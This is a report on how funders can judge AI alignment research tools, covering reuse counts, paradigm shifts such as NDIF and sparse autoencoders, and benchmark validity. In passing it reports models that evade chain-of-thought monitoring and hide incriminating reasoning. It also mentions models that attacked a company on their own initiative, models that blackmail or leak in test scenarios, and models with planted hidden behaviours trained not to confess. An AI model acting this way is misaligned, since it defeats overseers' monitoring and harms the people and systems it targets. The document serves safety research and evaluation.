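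Automatic text searches find uncited use, but they also make mistakes. Ecosyste.ms, an open service that links papers to software, lists 575 papers as mentioning a Python package called "script". Most of those papers probably only mention using a script. Mockus built a much larger network linking papers to code and tested it on 65 papers in which human readers had found open-source tools. It linked none of the 65 papers to the right code. The readers had found the tools' names in methods sections, while the network drew on abstracts, reference lists and web pages.

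Download counts can greatly overstate or understate how much a tool is used. *Best practices to evaluate the impact of biomedical research software* (Afiaz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) describes scripts that accidentally download the same package thousands of times. In Bioconductor, a large collection of biology software, 250 downloads in a package's first year may not indicate success, because even unsupported packages get about that many. Downloads of one package, affy, were twice as high in 2021 as in 2011, although newer technology had largely replaced the kind of data it analyses. Afiaz and colleagues suspect that some servers were still installing it from old lists. Counts are too low when an institution installs a program once for hundreds of people.

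Dependencies, meaning other programs that cannot run without the tool, are better evidence of reuse because they show that someone has built on it. They also reveal tools that few people notice. Mockus found a cryptography library with 9,459 dependent projects but only 150 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. Across 2,025 scientific projects on which others depended, the rank correlation between stars and dependents was just 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the dependents could be any software, scientific or not. Dependencies also miss people who run a tool directly, including most of those who download a model and experiment on it.

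Developers can manipulate all these numbers once funding depends on them. They can cite themselves, download their own package in a loop, publish trivial programs that depend on it, or give a survey team the names of their friends. Breadth is also fairly easy to fake, since an applicant needs only one friendly group in each agenda to write a paper or two. Counting independent research groups as well as papers makes manipulation harder, as does having the funder choose which users to interview. For a tool with a few hundred known uses, it is practical to read the papers and search public code, and the other numbers are best used to find users that this review missed.

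### New tools

One objection to measuring reuse is that it favours old tools, since a new tool could be better than its rivals and still have no users. Among the 44 biomedical tools and resources that Afiaz and colleagues examined, age explained more of the variation in use than any other factor they considered. Scientists also stay with established software for reasons other than quality. Wu and Murray give the example of geneticists who still use Excel years after colleagues publicised that it turns some gene names into dates.

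A funder can use evidence of intended use in place of past use. Prospective users could write 300-word letters naming the experiment they would run, who would run it and what they would use without the tool. Open Philanthropy's call began with an expression of interest of that length. Letters are easy to sign, so the funder should check later how many signatories used the tool, and give letters less weight in the next round if few did.

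A pilot gives stronger evidence. The funder pays for a year of limited service to groups from at least three agendas that did not help build the tool, and counts the experiments those groups finish. Funders can also judge a tool's progress against that of comparable tools. If similar tools took three years to reach a second agenda, a one-year-old tool with users in only one has not failed. The comparison has to include abandoned tools, or success will look more common than it is. Afiaz and colleagues likewise advise funders to compare tools only with others of a similar class.

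### Agendas that have no tools

A harder objection to counting reuse is that researchers study what their tools let them study. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field, more than half of the papers with a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that machine learning papers from 2015 to 2020 increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. Some of this concentration is useful, because shared datasets make results easier to compare. But a good tool can also draw researchers towards the questions it helps answer, and their use of it is then counted as demand. The count also misses important problems for which nobody has a tool.

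Even careful counts of reuse miss research that was never done because the tools for it didn't exist. The funder can set aside part of the budget for agendas without tools. Applicants would have to show which question researchers can't currently study and how the tool would let them study it, but they wouldn't need to show existing users. Experts from other agendas should review the applications, since they have the least reason to overrate them.

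The reserve should have a fixed size and a time limit for each grant. Otherwise, builders of unpopular tools could qualify by naming a new agenda and claiming their tool is the first of its kind in it. The reserve can't do much for agent foundations, which will still depend on ordinary research grants.

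## Testing whether a tool would survive a change of paradigm

Reuse counts describe the field as it is now, but a grant lasts several years, during which researchers may turn to different AI systems or questions. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 the company got the first results that convinced it that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Three years later, he writes, these models operate computers and carry out research projects. A five-year grant awarded at the start of 2023 would still be funding its tool.

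### Three changes that could strand a tool

Developers may change how they build AI. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers in order. Part of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reportedly runs the same block of layers several times instead (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*). Training methods change too, and companies increasingly sell agents, which take many actions with little supervision. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. A tool that records only one prompt and one answer would miss most of an incident like this.

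Researchers may also lose access to what they inspect. A company can stop publishing weights, or hide the reasoning its models write so that competitors can't use it to train cheaper models. Even if a company hides nothing, its models may begin to reason in ways that people can't read.

Finally, researchers may change their minds about what alignment is. A test of whether a model follows instructions is central to what Jha and colleagues call task reliability. If the field came to worry mainly about harmful social trends, fewer people would need the test's results. This loss would be easy to overlook because the test would still run and produce numbers.

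### Auditing a tool's assumptions

A funder can judge a particular tool's exposure to such changes in four steps:

1. List what has to be true for the tool to work and for its results to matter.
2. List the changes that could plausibly happen during the award.
3. Mark which assumptions each change would break.
4. Estimate what it would cost to adapt the tool after each break, and how long users would have to wait.

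Applicants can draft the list of assumptions their tool depends on, but they are likely to leave out beliefs that everyone around them shares, so someone from a rival agenda should add to it. The list should include scientific hypotheses, because a tool can lose its purpose when a theory behind it fails, even if AI systems and access to them stay the same. The funder should write the list of possible changes and use it for every applicant, because applicants who wrote their own would gain by predicting little change.

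The fourth step often decides the result. A tool that breaks every year and takes a week to repair is more robust than one that breaks once and needs rebuilding.

### Access to model internals and sparse autoencoders

This audit gives very different results for two interpretability tools. One is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American service for remote experiments on open models. NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF in 2024. The other is a published collection of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's activations into parts that people can understand.

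NDIF's users write their experiments with NNsight, free software that extends PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code that says which internal values to read or change. NNsight converts this code into a graph of operations instead of running it immediately, and can save the graph as a file or send it to NDIF. NDIF's servers insert these operations between the model's own computing steps and return the values the researcher asked for. In one of the paper's examples, a few lines of code activate three neurons in a Llama model, which then produces "lie" instead of "truth". Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, so none of them has to pay for a private one.

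NNsight separates the experiment from the code that runs the model, so engineers can change how a model runs without researchers rewriting their experiments. It gives access to the inputs and outputs of every PyTorch module in a model, whatever theory the researcher holds about them. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists an image generator as well as language models. NNsight also runs on researchers' own hardware, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains, so it could still be used if NDIF's service shut down.

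A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on another model's activations. They need it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. If **x** is the list of activations at one point in the model, the SAE approximates it, apart from a constant, as

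**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction the SAE has learned, and each *z* measures how active that direction is. Training pushes the SAE to reproduce **x** accurately while keeping nearly all the *z* values at zero. Researchers can then read the texts that activate a direction and give it a label, such as "legal terminology". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 directions for a small Gemma model and set them to use between 80 and 320 at a time.

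Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its open Gemma models. Such collections save other researchers from having to train their own. But each SAE fits one place in one model, so a new model needs a new set. The approach also depends on the hypothesis that SAEs can find the concepts a model uses.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared classifiers that used SAE directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on a further 3,850 from other datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards. On these unfamiliar prompts the linear probe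 was almost perfect and the SAE classifiers did worse, even after the team retrained the SAEs on chat data. The team had expected the SAE classifiers to do better, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

This and other work led the Google DeepMind team to give SAE research a lower priority, though in an earlier update it had named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. The researchers did not call SAEs useless, and one had helped them notice that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, an accidental pattern that a classifier could have learned. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment was a poor test of whether SAEs break activations down correctly, because even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers.

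Other studies have added to the doubts about SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives did as well as SAEs even at finding accidental patterns in data, though it did not rule out other uses. That work ran in parallel with DeepMind's and influenced the team's decision. Korznikov and colleagues later fixed parts of their SAEs at random values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's behaviour.

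These results did not make NNsight less useful, because a linear probe needs the same access to activations as an SAE. Most of the topics the DeepMind team turned to next, including comparing the internals of different models, also need that access. The table applies the audit to both tools. Its entries are judgements about likely costs, except for the fourth row, which draws on the results above.

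| Possible change | NNsight and NDIF | A collection of SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| New models of similar design | Engineers add support for each model | Researchers train a new set for each model |
| Models that loop through the same layers | Users need a way to select each pass, probably moderate work | Retraining, perhaps with a new method |
| Companies stop releasing strong open models | Limited to older models unless companies grant access | The same |
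| SAEs do not find the model's own concepts | Almost no effect | Loses its main purpose but keeps some exploratory uses |
| Alignment comes to mean mainly effects on society | Loses some users | Loses some users |

NDIF's main weaknesses are its dependence on open weights and the cost of keeping up with new models. *vLLM-Lens*, a post introducing a British government tool of the same name, reports that existing software either didn't support the largest open models or ran them too slowly. In the developers' test on a single graphics processor, the new tool was about ten times as fast as the most similar version of NNsight. However, they had tuned their tool on the same computers they used for the comparison, and a forthcoming version of NNsight matched it in a provisional test. Even so, despite its general design, NNsight needed further engineering to stay useful for the largest models, so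 a grant for such a tool has to include money for upkeep.

### The loss of readable reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought consists of the steps it writes before answering. People or other AI systems can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this opportunity promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

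Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that the evidence comes largely from such tests and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, but still concludes that the field needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reports that the trend toward models that are harder to monitor continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

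People disagree about how much the architecture matters. A model that runs through the same layers repeatedly does part of its reasoning without writing it down. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), published later, suggests that architecture and other factors both matter. Some changes of architecture help models solve problems without written reasoning, and so does making the underlying model better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can give it more control over what it writes.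 Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the paper concludes that monitoring will get harder as models improve.

By late 2025, Korbak and colleagues had warned that models' reasoning might not stay readable. A funder assessing a chain-of-thought monitor at that time could have assumed that readability would probably decline, and asked which parts of the tool would still be useful. A program that can also take in an agent's actions and activations would still work with some new code, while a collection of labelled reasoning texts might lose most of its value. Because the loss is gradual, the funder should lower its estimate of the tool's value over time instead of waiting for it to stop working.

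### How many useful years an award buys

Let *h* be the chance each year that a tool becomes useless, meaning that some change breaks it and repairing it would cost more than it is worth. If the tool is useful in its first year, the chance that it is still useful *t* years later is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. A five-year award therefore yields, on average,

1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + (1 − *h*)³ + (1 − *h*)⁴

useful years. The sum is about 4.1 if *h* is 0.1 and about 2.3 if *h* is 0.4.

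The audit helps the funder estimate *h*. Suppose any of three independent changes would make the tool obsolete, and each has a 10% chance of happening in a given year. Then *h* is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and the award yields 2.9 useful years. Several small weaknesses can therefore shorten a tool's useful life as much as one large weakness.

The number of useful years also limits additionality. In the earlier example, there was a 70% chance that someone else would provide an equally good tool after a one-year delay. A five-year award would then add about 1.9 useful years (0.3 × 4.1 + 0.7 × 1) if *h* is 0.1, and about 1.4 if *h* is 0.4.

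### Paying in stages

A funder that doesn't know whether a tool will outlast a change in the field can commit its money in stages. Suppose a tool costs $1 million a year for five years. Instead of promising the full $5 million at the start, the funder could promise two years and pay for the other three only if the tool is still useful when the third year begins.

| | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
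| Expected useful years | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Expected spending, all five years promised | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Expected spending, review after two years | $4.4 million | $3.1 million |
| Expected saving | $0.6 million | $1.9 million |

Staging the funding saves money only if the tool becomes obsolete, but the review does harm either way. Good engineers may leave before it, researchers may avoid a service that could close in a year, and reviewers may end a tool that is still useful. If this harm is equivalent to losing $1 million, staging is worth it for the riskier tool but not for the safer one.

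The reviewers should repeat the audit and ask which assumptions have failed. If they check only whether the team delivered what it promised, they may renew funding for a well-run tool that nobody needs any more.

Releasing a grant in stages protects only the money that the funder has not yet committed. NSF funded NDIF in stages, and the amount committed rose from $1.6 million in May 2024 to $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in a database of public awards. That was more than two-thirds of the announced $9 million, with over two and a half of the four years left. Any later check could have saved less than a third of the money. NDIF also has some protection because it runs on a general-purpose research cluster, whose processors other scientists could use if NDIF closed.

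Most of the cost of a collection of SAEs comes at the start, so releasing the funding year by year would save little. A funder could instead pay for SAEs for one model, and pay for the next model's only after outside groups have used the first set to do something they couldn't do otherwise.

### How much change to expect

Any value of *h* depends on a view of where AI is going, and researchers disagree widely about that. Some, particularly in agent foundations, believe that tools for present models miss the core problem, which is whether a system far more capable than people would still pursue the goals people intended. Studying weaker systems may reveal little about this, and a more capable one might behave well only for as long as it had to. A tool could then be used for many years and contribute nothing once such systems exist. Even Pachocki, whose company relies on present methods, doesn't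 claim they will be enough. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, quotes him as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

Others expect present methods to scale, and they have evidence too. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is the company's own measurement, and a model that is harder to monitor might receive fewer flags for that reason alone. The vLLM-Lens paper reports the same kind of lie-detection test on five models from different companies, ranging from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, so at least some techniques carry over from one model to another. If present methods do scale, specialised tools will last, and a funder that insists on general ones gives up performance for protection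 it doesn't need.

A funder doesn't have to decide who is right. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for funding work that would "matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". The argument is stronger for a government, because companies already have reason to pay for tools that suit their own methods.

If the funder thinks *h* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, it should average the useful years expected under each rate, which gives 3.2. Averaging the two rates first would give 3.1, a slight underestimate. If the tool is still useful at the start of the third year, the probability that *h* is 0.1 rises from 50% to 69%, and the funder can commit the remaining money with more confidence.

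Funders should account separately for the possibility that present tools miss the core problem, because it affects how much each year of a tool's use is worth. A funder who sees a one-in-three chance of this should reduce the value of every tool for present models by a third. The ranking of those tools stays the same, but the case for spending some of the money on theory gets stronger.

### Can a tool be too general?

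A tool that would survive any change of paradigm may still be of little use to alignment research. A cluster of graphics processors would survive almost any change in the theory of alignment, but that alone doesn't make it an alignment tool. The funder can account for this in the calculation above by multiplying the number of useful years by the benefit in each. Suppose a specialised tool saves each research group ten weeks a year and *h* is 0.4. Over five years it saves each group an expected 23 weeks. A general tool with *h* at 0.1 would have to save each group at least 5.6 weeks a year to match that.

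Generality also reduces a tool's performance. Researchers can do fewer things with vLLM-Lens than with NNsight, because it currently reads and changes only the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. But they can work quickly with models that are hard to run with other tools.

A funder can often support both a general layer, with long-term funding, and specialised tools that run on top of it, with small, short grants. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one processor. If the theory behind an SAE of that size fails, the funder has lost very little, and researchers can use the same access to activations to test the next idea.

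## Checking that a tool measures what it claims to measure

A tool can remain usable through every change in the field and give wrong results throughout. A faulty measurement in one paper misleads that paper's readers, but a fault in shared infrastructure introduces the same error into the work of every group that uses the tool. Those groups may then take their matching results as confirmation.

Suppose twenty groups each write their own test for deception, and each test independently has a one in five chance of being badly wrong. About four groups will have a bad test, and someone will probably look for the fault because their results conflict with those of the other sixteen. If all twenty groups share one test, there is a one in five chance that they are all wrong, and repeating the experiments with the same test won't reveal the fault.

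In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. One gives an SAE lower scores the longer it trains. Researchers improve SAEs in small steps, each starting from the variant that scored best, so the errors caused by a bad measure can accumulate.

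A shared tool attracts more scrutiny than a private one, and a correction to it reaches everyone who uses it. The most reliable measure Chanin tested was a later addition to SAEBench that uses 113 datasets, up from five in the original version. But shared tools only improve this way if somebody is paid to look for errors and publish corrections.

All this matters most for tools that produce scores or estimates. A service such as NDIF mainly has to return the right activations.

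### Reliability and the kinds of validity

A reliable tool gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Chanin ran each SAEBench measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for the steadiest measure and 23% for one setting of the noisiest. At that setting, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 for a researcher to be reasonably confident that one was better.

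The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that reliability is necessary but not enough, because a test can return the same wrong answer every time. A tool also needs construct validity, which means that it measures the property its users have in mind. A test of honesty that counts correct answers to factual questions lacks construct validity, because a model that knows little but never lies would score low.

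What a tool claims to measure must also exist as a single property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether models have a single tendency to decline harmful requests that could explain their answers on a well-known safety benchmark. If a model readily refuses questions about weapons but seldom refuses questions about fraud, one average score doesn't accurately describe how it responds to either topic.

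Nobody can observe construct validity directly, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence for it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) includes content validity among these, meaning that the test covers the whole property, not only the part that is easy to measure. Another kind is convergent validity, meaning that the score agrees with other measures of the same property.

Discriminant validity means that a tool's score does not merely track something else. In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't reveal this. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than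 with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

Predictive validity means the score forecasts what happens elsewhere, especially in real use. A model that refuses to leak files in a simulated office should also refuse when the files are real, but it may not if it recognised the simulation as a test. Tools for researchers need predictive validity too. *AuditBench* (2026) measured how much various tools helped an AI agent find hidden behaviours in other models. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not make the agent more successful.

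### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough review of construct validity in this field. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445, all of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its developers' claims.

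Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the property they measured, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as a typical example from alignment. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In 12.3%, the developers took all their test items from readily available data, and in another 27.0% they took some of them this way. Reviewers coded 46 of the articles twice, with only moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), so these percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

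Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Developers should define the property, measure only that property, choose representative tasks, state the limits of any data they reuse, check whether models saw the answers in training, report uncertainty, analyse errors, and justify their choice of tasks and scoring. Each recommendation comes with a checklist, and a funder could ask applicants to complete the checklists and explain every item they skip. However, most of the items concern design and reporting, so a developer can complete them conscientiously and still have an invalid test. A funder therefore also needs results that show whether the test is valid.

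Reviews from 2026 suggest the problem is worse for safety than for capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. In 68%, the model answered one isolated prompt at a time, although people increasingly use AI systems for long tasks.

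Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, but benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not. Some pairs with the same label ranked models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. This doesn't prove that any of them is badly made, because a label such as "bias" may cover several separate things, but it does mean that a funder can't assume a tool measures a property just because it is named after that property.

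In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers produced especially similar rankings. If a harness uses the same AI grader for all its safety tests, their agreement may partly come from how that grader scores answers.

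### Does a safety score only measure capability?

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested discriminant validity across the whole field. They asked whether models scored better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable, which would let a company present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Put the scores of all models on a set of capability benchmarks into a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
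2. Find the weights, one for each benchmark, that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. These weights are the first principal component, and a model's weighted total is its capability score.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same *n* models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and no models tie, the correlation is

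1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Ren and colleagues evaluated 26 chat models of the time, such as Llama 3 70B, on 12 capability benchmarks. A single capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. They then compared this score with results on safety benchmarks, arranging every scale so that higher meant safer.

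| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting misuse | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

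Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low and found that about half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For comparison, they note that the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. MT-Bench's 78.7% isn't directly comparable with that average, because it is a correlation with the combined score. A typical capability benchmark's correlation with the combined score is about 84% (the square root of 70.8%), so MT-Bench correlates with it almost as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does.

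Sometimes changing the scoring rule fixes a tool that doesn't measure what it claims to. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because its formula also rewards correct answers. Root mean square calibration error, which leaves out that reward, had a correlation of 20.1%.

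A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues warn. A program that gave every model a random score would pass this check.

### When safety and capability rise together

Later studies confirm that some safety benchmarks track capability, but the results vary widely. Desai and colleagues found that ethics benchmarks, among others, were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to each other. Their main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a model's rating on LMArena. It used LMArena as its measure of capability, but Ren and colleagues had classed the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark.

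The choice of models can also affect the result. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models, but weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the set to 40. With so few models, they could not rule out chance as the cause of the change.

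Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the online post that accompanied *Safetywashing*, raised a deeper objection. One commenter argued that the correlation between safety scores and capability describes how companies have trained models in the past. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so a valid safety test would show the two rising together. An applicant could also lower the correlation by choosing models that have had special safety training. A co-author of the paper agreed that the correlation does not prove a causal link, called it a practical starting point, and added that researchers should ideally find training methods that make safety rise with capability. If they succeed, a good safety test will correlate strongly with capability.

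Some tests are supposed to correlate with capability. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs a score that rises as models gain that ability. The post excludes such diagnostic tests from its argument, which concerns benchmarks that researchers try to improve on.

A high correlation should therefore lead the funder to ask for more evidence instead of rejecting the tool. The useful evidence is whether the score still agrees with another measure of safety among equally capable models. Let *a* be the correlation between the new score and the other measure, *b* the correlation between the new score and capability, and *c* the correlation between the other measure and capability. The correlation with capability held constant is

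(*a* − *b* × *c*) / √((1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²))

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 with capability. Adjusting for capability reduces the correlation between them to only 0.14, so nearly all their agreement came from capability. After a similar adjustment, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this supports AgentHarm as a measure of that behaviour but is little evidence about safety in general.

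### Cases with a planted answer

Correlations can't show whether a tool's findings are true if nobody knows the truth about the models being studied. Researchers can get around this by testing the tool on a case where they planted the answer. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. In the more realistic of two versions, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which many researchers would have taken as a good sign. Yet three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the planted features, and the best found 43%.

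A tool should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs can get similar interpretability scores on a trained model and on one with random weights, which has learned nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found a similar problem with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered to a model. Many aspects of the maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the model or its training labels.

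Testing a program that gives every record the same answer can expose a bad scoring rule. R-Judge tests whether models can identify unsafe behavior in records of AI agents' actions, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.527 on the first and 1 on the second, for an F1 of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beat five of the 21 models they tested. Averaging accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

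Planting test cases in whole language models takes more work. *AuditBench* provides 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, all also trained not to confess. The planting method affects the result. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method. A tool's success on behaviours planted with one method is therefore weak evidence that it would find a behaviour that arose naturally. For tools that trace behaviour to training data, retraining a model without certain documents can provide the known answer.

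The funder should see a tool's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. Suppose a tool flags 90% of the models with a planted hidden goal and 10% of the clean ones. If one real model in a hundred has a hidden goal, only about 8% of flagged models will have one (0.009 out of 0.108). The tool could still be useful for choosing models to examine more closely, but a flag would be poor evidence against any particular model.

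### What applicants should submit

An applicant whose tool produces measurements should submit four kinds of evidence:

1. Repeat runs: results from at least five runs on the same model, with the smallest difference between two models that the tool can reliably detect.
2. Planted cases: the tool's detection and false-alarm rates on cases made in several ways, compared with random guessing and with a program that always gives the same answer.
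3. Correlation with capability: the figure for a list of models chosen by the funder, with and without known safety interventions, and an explanation if it is high.
4. A tested prediction: a written forecast of how models released later will behave, followed by the result.

For five runs, Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference between two single scores at about 3.9 times the standard deviation. The runs should also vary the settings users are likely to change, since scores can depend on the harness. If most of the differences users care about are smaller than Chanin's threshold, users will need to average many runs, and the funder should add the cost of those runs to the tool's budget.

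Estimating a correlation reliably takes many models. If two scores are unrelated, their Spearman correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.14 for fifty. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. Models from one company also tend to resemble each other, so fifty models from three companies provide less evidence than fifty unrelated models would.

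Checking that a tool measures what it claims to measure needn't be expensive. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors for their whole study, which would cost $4,200 at a hypothetical $4 an hour, not counting staff or fees for commercial models. They also published their results, so an applicant can run a new test on some of the same models and compare.

Predictions are the hardest of the four to fake, provided that the funder receives them before anyone tests the new models. Wang and colleagues predicted that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks, originally −0.44, would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 in an enlarged set of models, with a margin of error that excluded −0.44. The result, −0.16, fell within the range, but its margin of error included −0.44. The enlarged set also contained the models that had suggested the prediction,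 so a funder should ask for separate results on models tested only after the prediction. In this case, those 13 models gave a correlation of +0.01. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently dated their notes. A funder could fix this problem by keeping each applicant's prediction on file.

### Tools that are too young to have much evidence

A new tool may have no comparable measure to check it against and no later models on which to test its predictions. Under the scoring rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a study can still get the top mark for construct validity if it is too new for comparable measures to exist and its authors acknowledge the gap. The study must still precisely define the property it measures, distinguish it from similar ones, and test or otherwise address other explanations for its results,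 such as memorised answers.

Even a prototype tool should come with repeat runs and a few planted cases, since neither requires users or a track record. The applicant should also name the most likely way the tool could be measuring the wrong thing, and describe a result that would show it. The applicant can measure the correlation with capability during the first year, but should file a forecast, with a date for checking it, before receiving the money. A group that didn't build the tool should do the checking, and the funder should pay for that separately.

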